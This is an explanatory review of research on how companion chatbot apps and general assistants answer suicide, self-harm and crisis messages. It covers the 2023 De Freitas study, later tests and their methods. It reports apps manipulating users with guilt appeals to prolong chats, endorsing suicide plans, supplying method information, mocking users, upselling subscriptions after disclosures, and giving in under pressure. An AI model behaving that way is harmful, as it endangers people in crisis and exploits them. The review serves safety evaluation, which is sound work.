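# How companion chatbot apps respond to crisis and self-harm messages: the 2023 study, its methods and later tests

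## Companion apps and the 2023 study of their crisis replies

A companion app is built to give its user an artificial friend, partner or confidant to talk to. Well-known examples include Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Talkie. The software replies at any hour in the voice of a character, sometimes a romantic one. Replika came out in 2017 and is among the largest of these apps. It has over 30.7 million downloads and about 542,000 monthly active users, according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), which suggests that most people who try it stop using it.

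A general assistant is a chatbot built for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It differs from a companion app more in design and marketing than in technology. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that companies have repackaged the same sort of language model for companionship, and that some people turn to ChatGPT for company anyway. Users still talk about the products differently. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that 19.5% of the App Store reviews they collected for Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of those for ChatGPT, although the two apps had almost identical average ratings. Replika's advertising at the time described the app as "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you", which gives users who believe it a reason to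 turn to the app in a crisis.

Companion app companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they benefit from long sessions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) analysed 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps and found that the apps answered more than a third with an emotional tactic, such as a guilt appeal, that could keep the user talking. This is a problem in a crisis, when the user may need to stop chatting and contact another person.

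Companion apps produce replies in different ways, which matters when interpreting the older results. Cleverbot, online since 2008, and SimSimi recombine messages that earlier users typed, as De Freitas and colleagues explain in the loneliness paper. When Cleverbot answers a suicidal user, its words therefore come from people who were probably talking about something else. Replika and Chai use generative AI, in which a language model composes a new reply each time.

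### Crisis messages

A crisis message suggests that the user may be in danger, for example from suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Researchers define the term differently. According to Smith and colleagues, the 2023 study counted homicidal as well as suicidal topics. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a test of language models, has separate categories for self-harm and suicidal ideation. Two studies of "crises" may therefore have graded replies to different kinds of messages.

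Some crisis messages are explicit: the user writes that they want to die. Others are indirect, and a reader has to infer the danger from a hint or the context. "I can't take this anymore" may refer to a job or to life itself. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review by Wang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), uses this phrase to illustrate a judgement that current systems rarely make. If the software misses the hint, a person in danger gets no referral to a crisis line, emergency service or clinician. If it raises the alarm over a figure of speech, it may distress the user, who may then trust it less. According to the clinical review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, adolescents typically speak of suicide in indirect and ambiguous language and disclose the facts gradually, so a test made up only of blunt statements would reveal little about how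 apps respond to them.

How far the suicidal thoughts have gone also matters. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide without a specific plan, while suicidal planning includes a chosen means, method or time. This distinction is separate from how openly the user speaks, since someone can state ideation bluntly or reveal a plan only through a factual question that looks innocent by itself. Planning makes the reply riskier, because an obliging answer may supply information the plan still lacked. Later tests have included the distinction. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), for example, treats ideation and planning as separate stages and scores them separately.

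### Studies 1a and 1b: what users write

*Chatbots and mental health*, by De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, examines how companion apps respond to crisis and self-harm messages. It appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* in October 2023 and is marketing research, which explains some of its choices. Of its four studies, Studies 1a and 1b use records of real conversations, Study 2 tests how commercial apps perform, and Study 3 is an experiment on consumers.

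De Freitas and colleagues examined what consumers had written to two companion apps, one in Study 1a and the other in Study 1b, to see whether users bring crises to these apps at all. Poor replies would matter less if they rarely did. Using two apps reduces the chance that the result reflects only the unusual users of one product. The researchers concluded that mental health crises were apparent in a "non-negligible minority" of conversations.

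One of the apps was Cleverbot. Smith and colleagues describe the data as 3,200 mental health conversations with real users, and report that 37% of these contained crisis messages. That figure is a share of mental health conversations, not of users or of all Cleverbot conversations, most of which presumably have nothing to do with mental health. In their 2025 paper on manipulation, De Freitas and colleagues summarize the earlier finding by writing that "a small percentage of users" disclose mental health crises, a description that would not fit 37%.

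The figure of 3,200 is open to some doubt, because it probably counts conversations on all topics and not only those about mental health. For the loneliness paper, De Freitas and colleagues obtained Cleverbot conversations from two days, one in September 2021 and one in February 2022, because the company's chief executive would release no more. They treated any silence of 30 minutes as the end of a conversation and counted 3,201 conversations, on all topics, from 2,650 users in the United States and Canada. That total is so close to 3,200 that the two figures probably describe the same sample.

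By a rough calculation, the difference is large. In the loneliness paper, two raters confirmed expressions of loneliness in 156 of the 3,201 conversations, or 4.9%. If mental health came up equally often, an assumption made only for illustration, 37% of 156 conversations would be about 58, or under 2% of the total. The true share could be higher or lower, but a share of about this size would fit the phrase "a small percentage" and would still mean a great many people in an app with millions of users.

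Conversation records capture unstaged exchanges, but they are much weaker evidence of what users meant or felt. A user who types that they want to die may be in danger, joking, or testing the chatbot, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text alone. Other users are in danger and never mention it. Transcripts also don't show what users did after closing the app, so Studies 1a and 1b cannot link any reply to later harm.

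An average over all conversations can also hide a concentration of crisis messages among certain users. Smith and colleagues cite research on SimSimi that compared about two million messages from its 1,994 most active users with about two million from 42,355 less active ones. The most active users were more likely to discuss depression, sadness and suicidal thoughts, and in a survey they were significantly more depressed. If other companion apps resemble SimSimi in this, a low overall rate is less reassuring, because the people at risk would be the ones who rely on the app most.

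### Study 2: how five apps replied

Study 2 examined the apps rather than their users. Real conversations are a poor basis for comparing apps because each app receives different messages from different people, so the researchers wrote the messages themselves. They sent more than 1,000 crisis messages, some more explicit than others, to five companion apps, and more than half of the replies were graded unhelpful or risky, Smith and colleagues report. According to *AI Chatbots* (2025), an episode of the science podcast Science Vs, the messages covered abuse as well as self-harm, and a mental health expert graded each reply as helpful, unhelpful or risky, where risky meant that the reply could make the person more likely to come to harm.

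In one example from the podcast, an app answered a message about self-harm by suggesting that the user talk to people with the same interest. The reply treats self-harm as a hobby, and the expert graded it risky. A filter that scans replies for dangerous words would miss it because the wording is harmless by itself, which is one reason researchers grade a reply together with the message that prompted it.

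De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps were often unable to recognise a crisis or respond to it properly. Wang and colleagues report that 56.6% of self-harm prompts were correctly flagged, but they credit this figure jointly to the 2023 paper and a qualitative study of ChatGPT, so it is not safe to treat it as a result of Study 2.

Two reviews give figures for the 2023 study that seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues cite it for the statement that more than 38% of replies were "unhelpful or misleading", while Smith and colleagues report that more than half were unhelpful or risky. Both statements could be true, but the reviews are probably counting different things. The 38% may cover only one of the bad grades, or only replies where the app had detected the crisis, since Wang and colleagues mention it while discussing what happens after detection. Neither review breaks the total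 down by grade. The safer reading is that bad replies were common in this test and that the exact failure rate depends on which grades are counted as failures.

The test shows that these apps gave poor answers to the kinds of messages users really send, and did so too often for bad luck to explain. Its percentage is not the chance that a real user in crisis gets a bad reply, because the researchers chose the mix of explicit and indirect messages, and a different mix would probably have given a different total. A pooled figure for five apps can also hide large differences between them. The scripted messages also lacked the weeks of earlier chat that a real user may have had with the app, and that history could make the app's answer better or worse. Later single-message tests have most of the same limits.

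The study describes an earlier generation of companion apps, so readers can't assume its percentages apply to the apps on sale in late 2026. De Freitas and colleagues wrote the first version of the paper in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the Cleverbot sample is the one from the loneliness paper, those conversations are even older.

Julian De Freitas told Science Vs that the apps probably failed because nobody had trained them to deal with such messages, though he was still surprised at how badly they did. Companies can fix a lack of training. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that general chatbots have since improved significantly over earlier models in responding when a simulated young user says outright that they want to end their life. Companion apps may not have caught up. In October 2026, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable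 Users* still found more harmful features in the replies of companion apps than in those of general-purpose models, in every condition tested.

### Study 3: how consumers reacted

In the last study, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment on how consumers react when an app gives an unhelpful or risky reply. Consumers reacted negatively, which the researchers took as a sign of reputational risk for companies that sell generative AI.

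This is a marketing question, and a sensible one, because a firm with little interest in clinical arguments may still care about losing customers. The manipulation paper suggests which outcomes researchers in this field tend to measure. In it, De Freitas and colleagues asked people whether they intended to leave the app, how likely they were to speak badly of it, and how far they thought the company was legally liable.

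Study 3 does not show whether bad replies make people in crisis worse, because disapproval is a poor guide to harm. Consumers may dislike a cold, formulaic referral that does no damage, and a person in despair may be grateful for a warm reply that agrees with their hopelessness, though it would alarm a clinician. Measuring harm would require following people in crisis over time, and an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers expose them to risky replies on purpose.

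The commercial pressure the study points to may also be weaker than the result implies, because consumers can punish a company only for replies they hear about, and most crisis conversations with a companion app take place in private. De Freitas and Cohen (2024) later turned to regulation instead, arguing in *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps* that current American rules are poorly equipped for apps whose replies sometimes raise the risk of harm.

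## Sending one crisis message and grading the reply

In a single-message test, researchers grade an app's reply to one scripted message or to a short fixed series of them. The 2023 paper included a performance test of this kind, and several teams have since run their own. Each time, researchers follow much the same steps. They choose the apps, write the messages, set up accounts, collect the replies, write a rubric and have raters apply it. A decision at any of these steps can change the result substantially, and such decisions explain why some published results look contradictory.

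### Building the test

A test's result describes only the apps chosen for it. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues selected the most visited consumer chatbots, excluding those with pornographic content or an explicit mental health purpose. Testers of an app like Character.AI must also choose a character, because it hosts tens of millions that users have made, and a result for one may not hold for another. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025) searched three such platforms for "psychologist" and "therapist" and tested the most used character they found on each. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* covers Character.AI in the roles of a best friend, a bully and a therapist.

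The difficulty of a single-message test depends on the messages chosen. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by McBain and colleagues on three general assistants. All three declined to answer the questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between low, medium and high risk. A test made up only of the extremes would not have revealed this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when general assistants were asked how urgently a person needed care. They underrated only 5.5% of emergencies, but chose the right level for just 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. The messages in that test contained every relevant fact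 and had a median length of 564 words, so the assistants never had to draw information out of a reluctant user.

Account settings matter because an app may adapt its replies to stored information about the user. Replika gives new users a questionnaire, which Sobowale and colleagues filled in with the same neutral answers each time. They also used free versions of the apps, and separate accounts so that one rater's chats would not influence the replies another received. Age is harder to hold constant. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, found that four of ten bots asked new users to confirm that they were 18 or over, then readily talked to users who gave a much younger age. An app may respond differently to a tester who claims to be an adult at sign-up and a teenager in the chat than to one who claims to be a teenager throughout.

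Researchers have to decide how many times to send each message, because generative AI can answer the same message differently each time. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent every question 100 times. ChatGPT's consumer app gave a direct answer to one high-risk question in 34 of the 100 runs, so a researcher who asked only once could have recorded that the app answers the question directly or that it doesn't. Brewster and colleagues held one conversation per scenario with each chatbot, which is enough to estimate an average across many chatbots but not to judge any single one.

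The last steps are choosing a rubric and raters. Brewster and colleagues used two pediatricians who did not know which chatbot had produced which transcript. This matters because a rater who expects companion apps to do badly may mark them down. The two graded separately and then discussed their disagreements. Raters often disagree. In pilot grading, Sobowale and colleagues measured agreement between their raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was only 0.60 at first, and rose to 0.81 after the raters had more training and the team clarified the criteria.

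Training cannot remove every disagreement, because clinicians disagree too. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 50 clinicians rated the urgency of written cases, and pairs agreed 63.1% of the time on average. In *DistressBench*, a set of 718 scripted test conversations, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians agreed least on whether a reply showed any recognition of the crisis. Some wanted the reply to name the user's distress, and others accepted recognition without naming it. Raters agree more on simpler questions, but the answers give researchers less information. In the study by Cantor and colleagues, human raters only had to decide whether a reply answered the question, and they agreed on 97.3% of replies.

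### Fifteen companion apps and 45 conversations

Brewster and colleagues tested 15 companion apps and 10 general assistants. One investigator played an adolescent in three scenarios, adapted from medical teaching cases on suicidal ideation, sexual assault and substance use, and sent each chatbot standard prompts. This produced 45 conversations with companion apps and 30 with general assistants. Pediatricians scored empathy, understandability and clinical appropriateness from 1 to 3. They also recorded whether the chatbot recognised that the user needed more care and whether it referred the user to a specific resource.

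| Top score, or "yes" | Companion apps (of 45) | General assistants (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 10 (22.2%) | 25 (83.3%) |
| Empathetic | 19 (42.2%) | 28 (93.3%) |
| Understandable | 32 (71.1%) | 29 (96.7%) |
| Recognised the need for more care | 18 (40.0%) | 27 (90.0%) |
| Gave a referral | 5 (11.1%) | 22 (73.3%) |

The companion apps did worse on every measure, including empathy, which their makers advertise. They recognised the need for more care in 18 conversations but gave a referral in only five, so at least 13 of the 18 users would have received no specific resource. Rein and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in 25 general-purpose models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one clinician-specified step towards help, though in most of those it still offered some route to a human.

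The 22.2% rated appropriate includes only conversations that received the top score. The other 35 include middling ones as well as bad ones, so the figure does not mean that 77.8% of replies were dangerous. Only 15 of the companion app conversations were about suicide, since suicidal ideation was one of three scenarios. Brewster and colleagues report that ratings were comparable across the scenarios, but with so few conversations in each, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

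The 45 conversations are also not independent observations, because three come from each app, and an app that lacks a crisis response in one scenario probably lacks it in the others. Ten appropriate conversations could come from ten apps that each did well once, or from four apps, three of which did well every time. The percentage is the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the apps never gave an appropriate reply.

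Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample size to an effective size of *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of conversations, *m* is the number per app and *ρ* is the correlation between results within an app. Here *n* is 45 and *m* is 3. The effective size is 45 with no correlation, 22.5 with a correlation of 0.5, and 15, the number of apps, if each app behaves the same way in all three scenarios. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval around 22.2% runs from about 13% to 36% with 45 independent conversations, and from about 8% to 47% with 15.

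Brewster and colleagues compared the two groups with Fisher's exact test, which treats each conversation as independent, so their p-values are probably too small. The difference would still be significant if each app counted only once. If 3 of 15 companion apps and 8 of 10 general assistants replied appropriately, which is close to the observed rates, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. We can therefore be more confident that the groups differ than about the exact rate for either.

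Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the assistants they tested underrated 23 of 415 emergencies. If those trials were independent, the interval for the underrating rate would be about 4% to 8%. After correcting for the trials coming from only 15 chatbots and a limited set of related cases, the researchers reported an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%.

### Why no chatbot was adequate in another test

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) found much worse results when they sent 29 chatbots a series of messages based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common tool for assessing suicide risk. The messages progressed from depressed mood to an announcement of an imminent attempt. The researchers graded no chatbot adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Marginal meant that the intervention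 fell short but did not seem likely to worsen the risk. In one of the worst replies, a chatbot answered a statement of suicidal intent by praising the user's determination.

This seems hard to reconcile with Brewster and colleagues' finding that general assistants responded appropriately in 83.3% of conversations. The difference in samples explains part of the gap. Scienceline counts 24 chatbots intended for mental health care and five general-purpose models, while Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes all 29 as apps that advertise mental health support. On either count, most were specialised products, which Brewster and colleagues excluded. The messages also went beyond suicidal ideation to an imminent attempt, which calls for a stronger response.

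The rubrics differ even more. Brewster and colleagues graded each quality separately, so a conversation could be appropriate without including a referral. Of the general assistants' conversations, 25 were appropriate and 22 included a referral, so at least three were appropriate without one. Pichowicz and colleagues gave each chatbot one overall grade, based on whether it responded consistently and responsibly, recommended a specialist, supplied the correct emergency number and stated its limits clearly.

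A combined grade is harder to pass, but that alone cannot explain a score of zero. In Brewster and colleagues' figures, the general assistants failed the five measures a total of 19 times, so at least 11 of their 30 conversations passed all five. The specific requirements must matter too, most clearly the one for an emergency number. Scienceline reports that 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care first gave numbers for a different country. According to Wroclaw Medical University, most of the numbers were American, and only just over half of the apps gave the right one after the testers entered a location. A team in Boston would have had no reason to mark an American number wrong.

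Requiring a chatbot to state its limits also sets a high bar. Rein and colleagues included a similar criterion in every test conversation, and the median model met it only 8.3% of the time. Their results also depend heavily on the grading rule. The median model satisfied 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, but it satisfied every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations.

The stricter rule may not always be better for users. Pichowicz argues that a chatbot should say that it cannot help and that the user should seek professional help immediately, but Sobowale and colleagues cite research in which young adults disliked that kind of reply to suicidal thoughts. Giving a wrong emergency number is clearly a failure, whereas a blunt disclaimer may satisfy the rubric and still put the user off. The 14 chatbots rated inadequate are therefore more worrying than the fact that none was rated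 adequate.

### A veiled message

Clark tested whether bots would oppose harmful or unwise proposals from troubled teenagers. He played three fictional teenagers and put six proposals to each of ten bots: two general assistants, two companion apps (Replika and Nomi), two therapist characters on role-playing platforms and four products marketed as therapeutic support. Clark reports that the bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%, although the counts in the paper's tables add up to 20.

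Only one of the six proposals concerned suicide, so the 32% is not a failure rate for crisis messages. In that scenario, a depressed 15-year-old girl who had cut herself off from friends and family said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity" within days. Three of the ten bots, including both companion apps, supported the proposal. Clark doubts that they recognized the phrase as a euphemism for suicide. All ten bots responded clearly and emphatically when a teenager spoke openly of self-harm, so the failure seems to lie in detecting the danger rather than in responding once it is detected.

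Clark's study provides useful but limited evidence about indirect messages. He chose the bots and wrote the scenarios himself, and the study used only one veiled proposal and two companion apps. Each interaction lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so this was not strictly a single-message test. Clark praised the bots and pressed them to take a clear position. Several raised concerns at first and endorsed the idea only after he pressed them, so a rater who saw only the first reply would have scored them higher.

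### Testing the model instead of the product

Researchers can test a language model through the consumer app, as the public uses it, or through a programming interface, which developers use to build the model into their own products. The programming interface is faster and cheaper, and both Weilnhammer and colleagues and Rein and colleagues used it. Their results may not carry over to the apps.

Cantor and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide. They asked each model every question 100 times through its programming interface and 100 times through its consumer app, which produced 30,000 replies. A judge model labeled a reply direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. It labeled 77.4% of replies direct through the programming interface and 62.2% in the consumer apps. For questions that clinicians had rated very high risk,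 the rates were 24.8% and 4.6%.

The averages hide large differences between products. On the very-high-risk questions, Claude gave 289 direct replies out of 600 through the programming interface and none in its app, while ChatGPT gave 1 through the interface and 35 in the app. Gemini was slightly more direct in its app across all 30 questions. A researcher who has tested a model through only one channel therefore can't safely guess whether it will be more or less direct in the other.

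When a user asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, a direct answer is usually the right one. But Grok's consumer app never gave one in 100 attempts, while the same company's model gave one every time through the programming interface. An app's extra safeguards can block useful replies along with dangerous ones.

Cantor and colleagues tested no companion apps, but their result matters for them. A company that builds a companion on someone else's model does not automatically get the safeguards of that model's consumer app. It adds a character and whatever protections it chooses. The researchers expect such products to fall somewhere between the two rates they measured. That is plausible for an ordinary product, but instructions to play a devoted partner might push the rate outside that range. Only testing the companion app itself would show whether they do.

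### Replication, and what one message misses

Brewster and colleagues come closest to replicating the poor results that De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2023. Both teams sent scripted messages to commercial companion apps and had experts grade the replies. They reached the same broad conclusion with different messages and a different rubric, which strengthens the finding, but there is no reason to expect their percentages to match. The two companion apps Clark tested also responded poorly to a single indirect message. Pichowicz and colleagues found a similar weakness, but mainly in mental health chatbots, so their study doesn't replicate the 2023 finding. The comparison by Cantor and colleagues addresses a different question.

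Sobowale and colleagues add some support from longer chats, in which raters posed as distressed young people to five chatbots, including Replika and characters on Chai and Character.AI. The chatbots earned only 31 of 80 possible marks for monitoring and handling risk. The raters also noted that Replika recommended a paid subscription immediately after a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and that the Chai character asked for payment to discuss them further. A rubric limited to empathy and referral would miss both responses.

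The main weakness of a single-message test is that it leaves out the user's other chats with the app. Sobowale and colleagues cite an average of 298 conversations per user per month on Character.AI. Later replies may also be worse than the first. Common Sense Media (2025) found that general assistants often gave scripted, appropriate answers to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges, and that these answers hid failures in longer ones.

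Rein and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 74.2% of weighted criteria in single exchanges to 68.5% in conversations that mostly had three user messages. They could not tell whether replies got worse as the conversation went on or whether the longer cases were harder. They also scripted the user's messages, so the next message was the same whether the model had calmed the user or made things worse.

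## Simulating a whole conversation with a user in crisis

In a simulated conversation, a language model plays the user and responds to each of the app's replies, so the conversation can change course, unlike a fixed script. But no two apps receive the same messages, so differences in their replies may come partly from the course each conversation happened to take.

### How researchers run the test

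Researchers begin with a persona, a written description of an invented user's history, state of mind and way of talking. A language model plays this persona and chats with the app for a set number of turns, each with one message and one reply. A model judge, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater, then grades the transcript. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which used 16-turn conversations, clinically informed personas have become standard in safety testing of mental health AI.

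Juneja and Lomidze applied this method to Replika in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They had three chatbots draft personas, and a clinical psychologist picked the most suitable drafts. The nine personas included people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eating disorders, and one man from the misogynistic "incel" community. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play all nine, partly because it rarely broke off a role-play with a safety warning.

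Each persona used a paid account with Replika set up as a boyfriend or girlfriend. The persona and Replika first exchanged about 40 rounds of getting-acquainted chat, because an app may treat a new account differently from an established one. The persona then raised risky subjects in separate scenarios of up to 15 turns. A second model checked whether each message suited the persona and the scenario, and sent about a quarter back to be rewritten.

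*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* presents a similar test called MIRROR-Eval, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority developed with the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Its six personas range from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow and draw on a Singaporean study of people who had died by suicide. Each persona has one version with suicidal ideation and another with suicidal planning. Conversations lasted 20 turns because most pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about turn 15.

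### Replika and the nine personas

Juneja and Lomidze collected 1,674 exchanges with Replika, and their judge labelled 15.2% of the replies harmful. A reply counted as harmful if it normalised risky behaviour, reinforced a harmful belief or otherwise undermined the user's safety. Replika was rarely hostile. It supported or mirrored the user in 90.9% of replies and refused or set a limit in 1.4%. Such support is dangerous when the user proposes something dangerous, and 65.8% of replies were harmful after a persona stated a risky intention or asked for help with one. When the researchers repeated the test with two neutral romantic characters on Character.AI, the judge labelled 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful.

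The rate depended heavily on the subject. It was 43.8% to 62.5% in the eating disorder scenarios, 56.2% when a persona with PTSD described drinking to cope, and 46.9% when a depressed persona wanted to withdraw from other people. It was much lower for self-harm (6.2%), passive suicidal ideation (6.2%) and active suicidal ideation (0.0%).

Those low figures offer limited reassurance. The percentages are consistent with about 32 replies per scenario, from one conversation with each of the two depressed personas, so 6.2% means two harmful replies. Even if the replies were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 21%, and for the scenario with no harmful replies it would reach about 11%. The "active" label also overstates that scenario's severity, because the persona admits to thinking that others would be better off without them but states no intention to act. Neither suicide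 scenario involved planning.

The 15.2% is therefore the rate of harmful replies across all the graded chats, not just in response to crisis messages. One scenario, a risky sexual role-play that all nine personas went through, produced about 70 harmful replies, while the suicide scenarios produced two. More than a fifth of the graded replies came from the getting-acquainted chat. The overall rate is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's rates for each type of persona imply a total of 237 harmful replies, or 14.2%.

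### MIRROR-Eval and the move from ideation to planning

MIRROR-Eval covers only suicide and has 960 conversations, 120 for each product or character. The judge checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and recorded a red flag for each kind it found. The main measure is the share of conversations with five or more red flags.

| Product or character | Conversations with five or more red flags | Average flags, ideation | Average flags, planning |
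|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | under 2 | under 2 |

Three of the four general assistants did far better than the companion apps, as in the test by Brewster and colleagues. The fourth, Grok, did about as badly as Replika, so a product sold as a general assistant is not necessarily safer. A character presented as a therapist was no safer than one designed as a bully.

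*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for many kinds of harm by having them play companion characters. The data are from May to July 2026, and newer models have appeared since. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 5.4% of seven-turn conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.1%, but Qwen3-32B, an older open model, did so in 57.9%. A companion app's safety may therefore depend greatly on which model its maker uses, and companies often change that model without telling users.

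The gap between the products widened from ideation to planning. Replika's average number of flags tripled, while GPT-5.5's fell by more than half. The added flags on the companion apps were also among the most serious. Of their 240 planning conversations, 170 included at least one of three kinds of harmful reply: presenting suicide as peaceful or normal, endorsing the plan or helping with preparations, and supplying information about methods. About a quarter of the 240 included all three. The companion apps gave a referral in 17.9% of planning conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general assistants.

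Some of the increase may come from the test itself. The researchers note that the judge may be more sensitive to explicit content and that the simulated user may behave differently at the planning stage. Six personas are also too few for a stable average. For the widow, the companion apps' average rose from 11.2 flags to 29.2, but for a 26-year-old woman it fell from 14.2 to 8.9.

### Why recognising the crisis was not enough

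MIRROR-Eval found that chatbots could recognise a crisis and still give harmful replies. Clark's study had suggested that the main problem was spotting the danger, because the bots it tested responded well when a teenager spoke openly of self-harm. In MIRROR-Eval, Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85.0% of conversations but received five or more red flags in 82.5%. Across the general assistants, better recognition went with only slightly fewer harmful replies (correlation −0.165). In one conversation where the crisis counted as recognised, Character.AI's therapist mocked a man who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. In another, Grok gave crisis lines in the same reply that affirmed a girl's wish to disappear.

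Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on a much larger test, in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between general chatbots and users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but some replies again urged the user to seek support and then supplied the harmful material anyway.

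For the Character.AI characters, MIRROR-Eval also found that full recognition fell from 61.7–88.3% of conversations at ideation to 16.7–28.3% at planning, even though the user makes the danger plainer at planning. The scoring rule probably explains part of the fall, because a conversation cannot count as fully recognised if the app misses even one message about planning or acting, and most such messages come in planning conversations. But the harmful flags, which do not depend on this rule, rose between the same two stages.

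### Two results for Replika

Juneja and Lomidze found 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, while MIRROR-Eval found five or more red flags in 76.7% of its conversations. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of replies and the second is a share of conversations. If each reply had an independent 15.2% chance of being harmful, 20 replies would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.848²⁰) of including at least one harmful reply, but only about an 18% chance of including five or more.

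Harmful replies cluster in certain scenarios, so they are not independent. By a rough calculation, giving each of Juneja and Lomidze's scenarios its own rate raises the 18% to about 30%, still far below 76.7%.

Counting by conversation also makes any product look worse as conversations get longer, because each reply is another chance to fail. Liao and colleagues found that the average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. Only 16.4% of the seven-turn failures began with the first reply, so a single-message test would have missed most of them. However, a constant 9.8% risk per reply would produce at least one failure in about 51% of seven-turn conversations, so the rise does not show that the models got worse as conversations went on.

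A single reply can receive several flags, which explains more of the gap. One Replika conversation in MIRROR-Eval received 34 red flags in 20 replies, and two very bad replies could be enough to reach the threshold of five flags. If 15.2% of replies were harmful, a 20-turn conversation would contain about three harmful replies. At two flags each, they would produce six flags, which is Replika's average at the ideation stage.

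That match depends on using 15.2% as the rate for suicidal ideation, but Juneja and Lomidze's own suicide scenarios had rates of 6.2% and 0.0%. At 6.2%, fewer than 1% of 20-turn conversations would contain five or more harmful replies. The figures in MIRROR-Eval imply that about 58% of Replika's ideation conversations had five or more flags. The two studies therefore differ more on suicidal ideation than their headline figures suggest.

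Differences between the rubrics probably explain much of this. Replika's most common flag at ideation was for minimising or deflecting, which made up 2.5 of the six flags per conversation. MIRROR-Eval gives this flag when a reply treats an explicit crisis as ordinary distress or abruptly changes the subject. Juneja and Lomidze test whether a reply made things worse, so a kind but inadequate reply could easily pass. They also regard steering the conversation to a safer subject as protective, so a reply that MIRROR-Eval flags could count in Replika's favour in their study.

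The personas differ too. All six in MIRROR-Eval are isolated and withdrawn as well as suicidal, and those problems come up in the same conversation. Juneja and Lomidze tested withdrawal in a separate scenario, where Replika did badly, at times telling the user that they needed nobody else. Replika may also have changed between the tests. Judging by the models they used, Juneja and Lomidze probably tested it in 2025, up to a year before the MIRROR-Eval team did. MIRROR-Eval has 60 ideation conversations with Replika, compared with two for each of the earlier suicide scenarios, so chance could explain some of the difference.

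The results for planning are easier to reconcile. Juneja and Lomidze did not test planning, but they found that 65.8% of replies were harmful after a persona stated a risky intention. At that rate, 20 replies would almost certainly include at least five harmful ones, and MIRROR-Eval's figures imply that about 95% of Replika's planning conversations reached five flags. The comparison is loose because the intentions in Juneja and Lomidze's study mostly concerned other risks, such as skipping meals or drinking. Still, both studies suggest that Replika tends to go along with what the user proposes. How it responds to suicidal thoughts without a plan is much less certain.

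### How reliable are the model judges?

Juneja and Lomidze labelled 250 exchanges by hand, and their judge, GPT-5, gave the same safety label in 86.8% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a judge that called every reply harmless would have scored about 85% if harmful replies were as rare in that sample as in the whole set. If the humans and the judge each marked 15.2% of replies harmful, this level of agreement would mean that the judge caught only about 57% of the replies the humans considered harmful. The reported rate of harmful replies could then be close to the true rate, but the judge would often be flagging the wrong replies.

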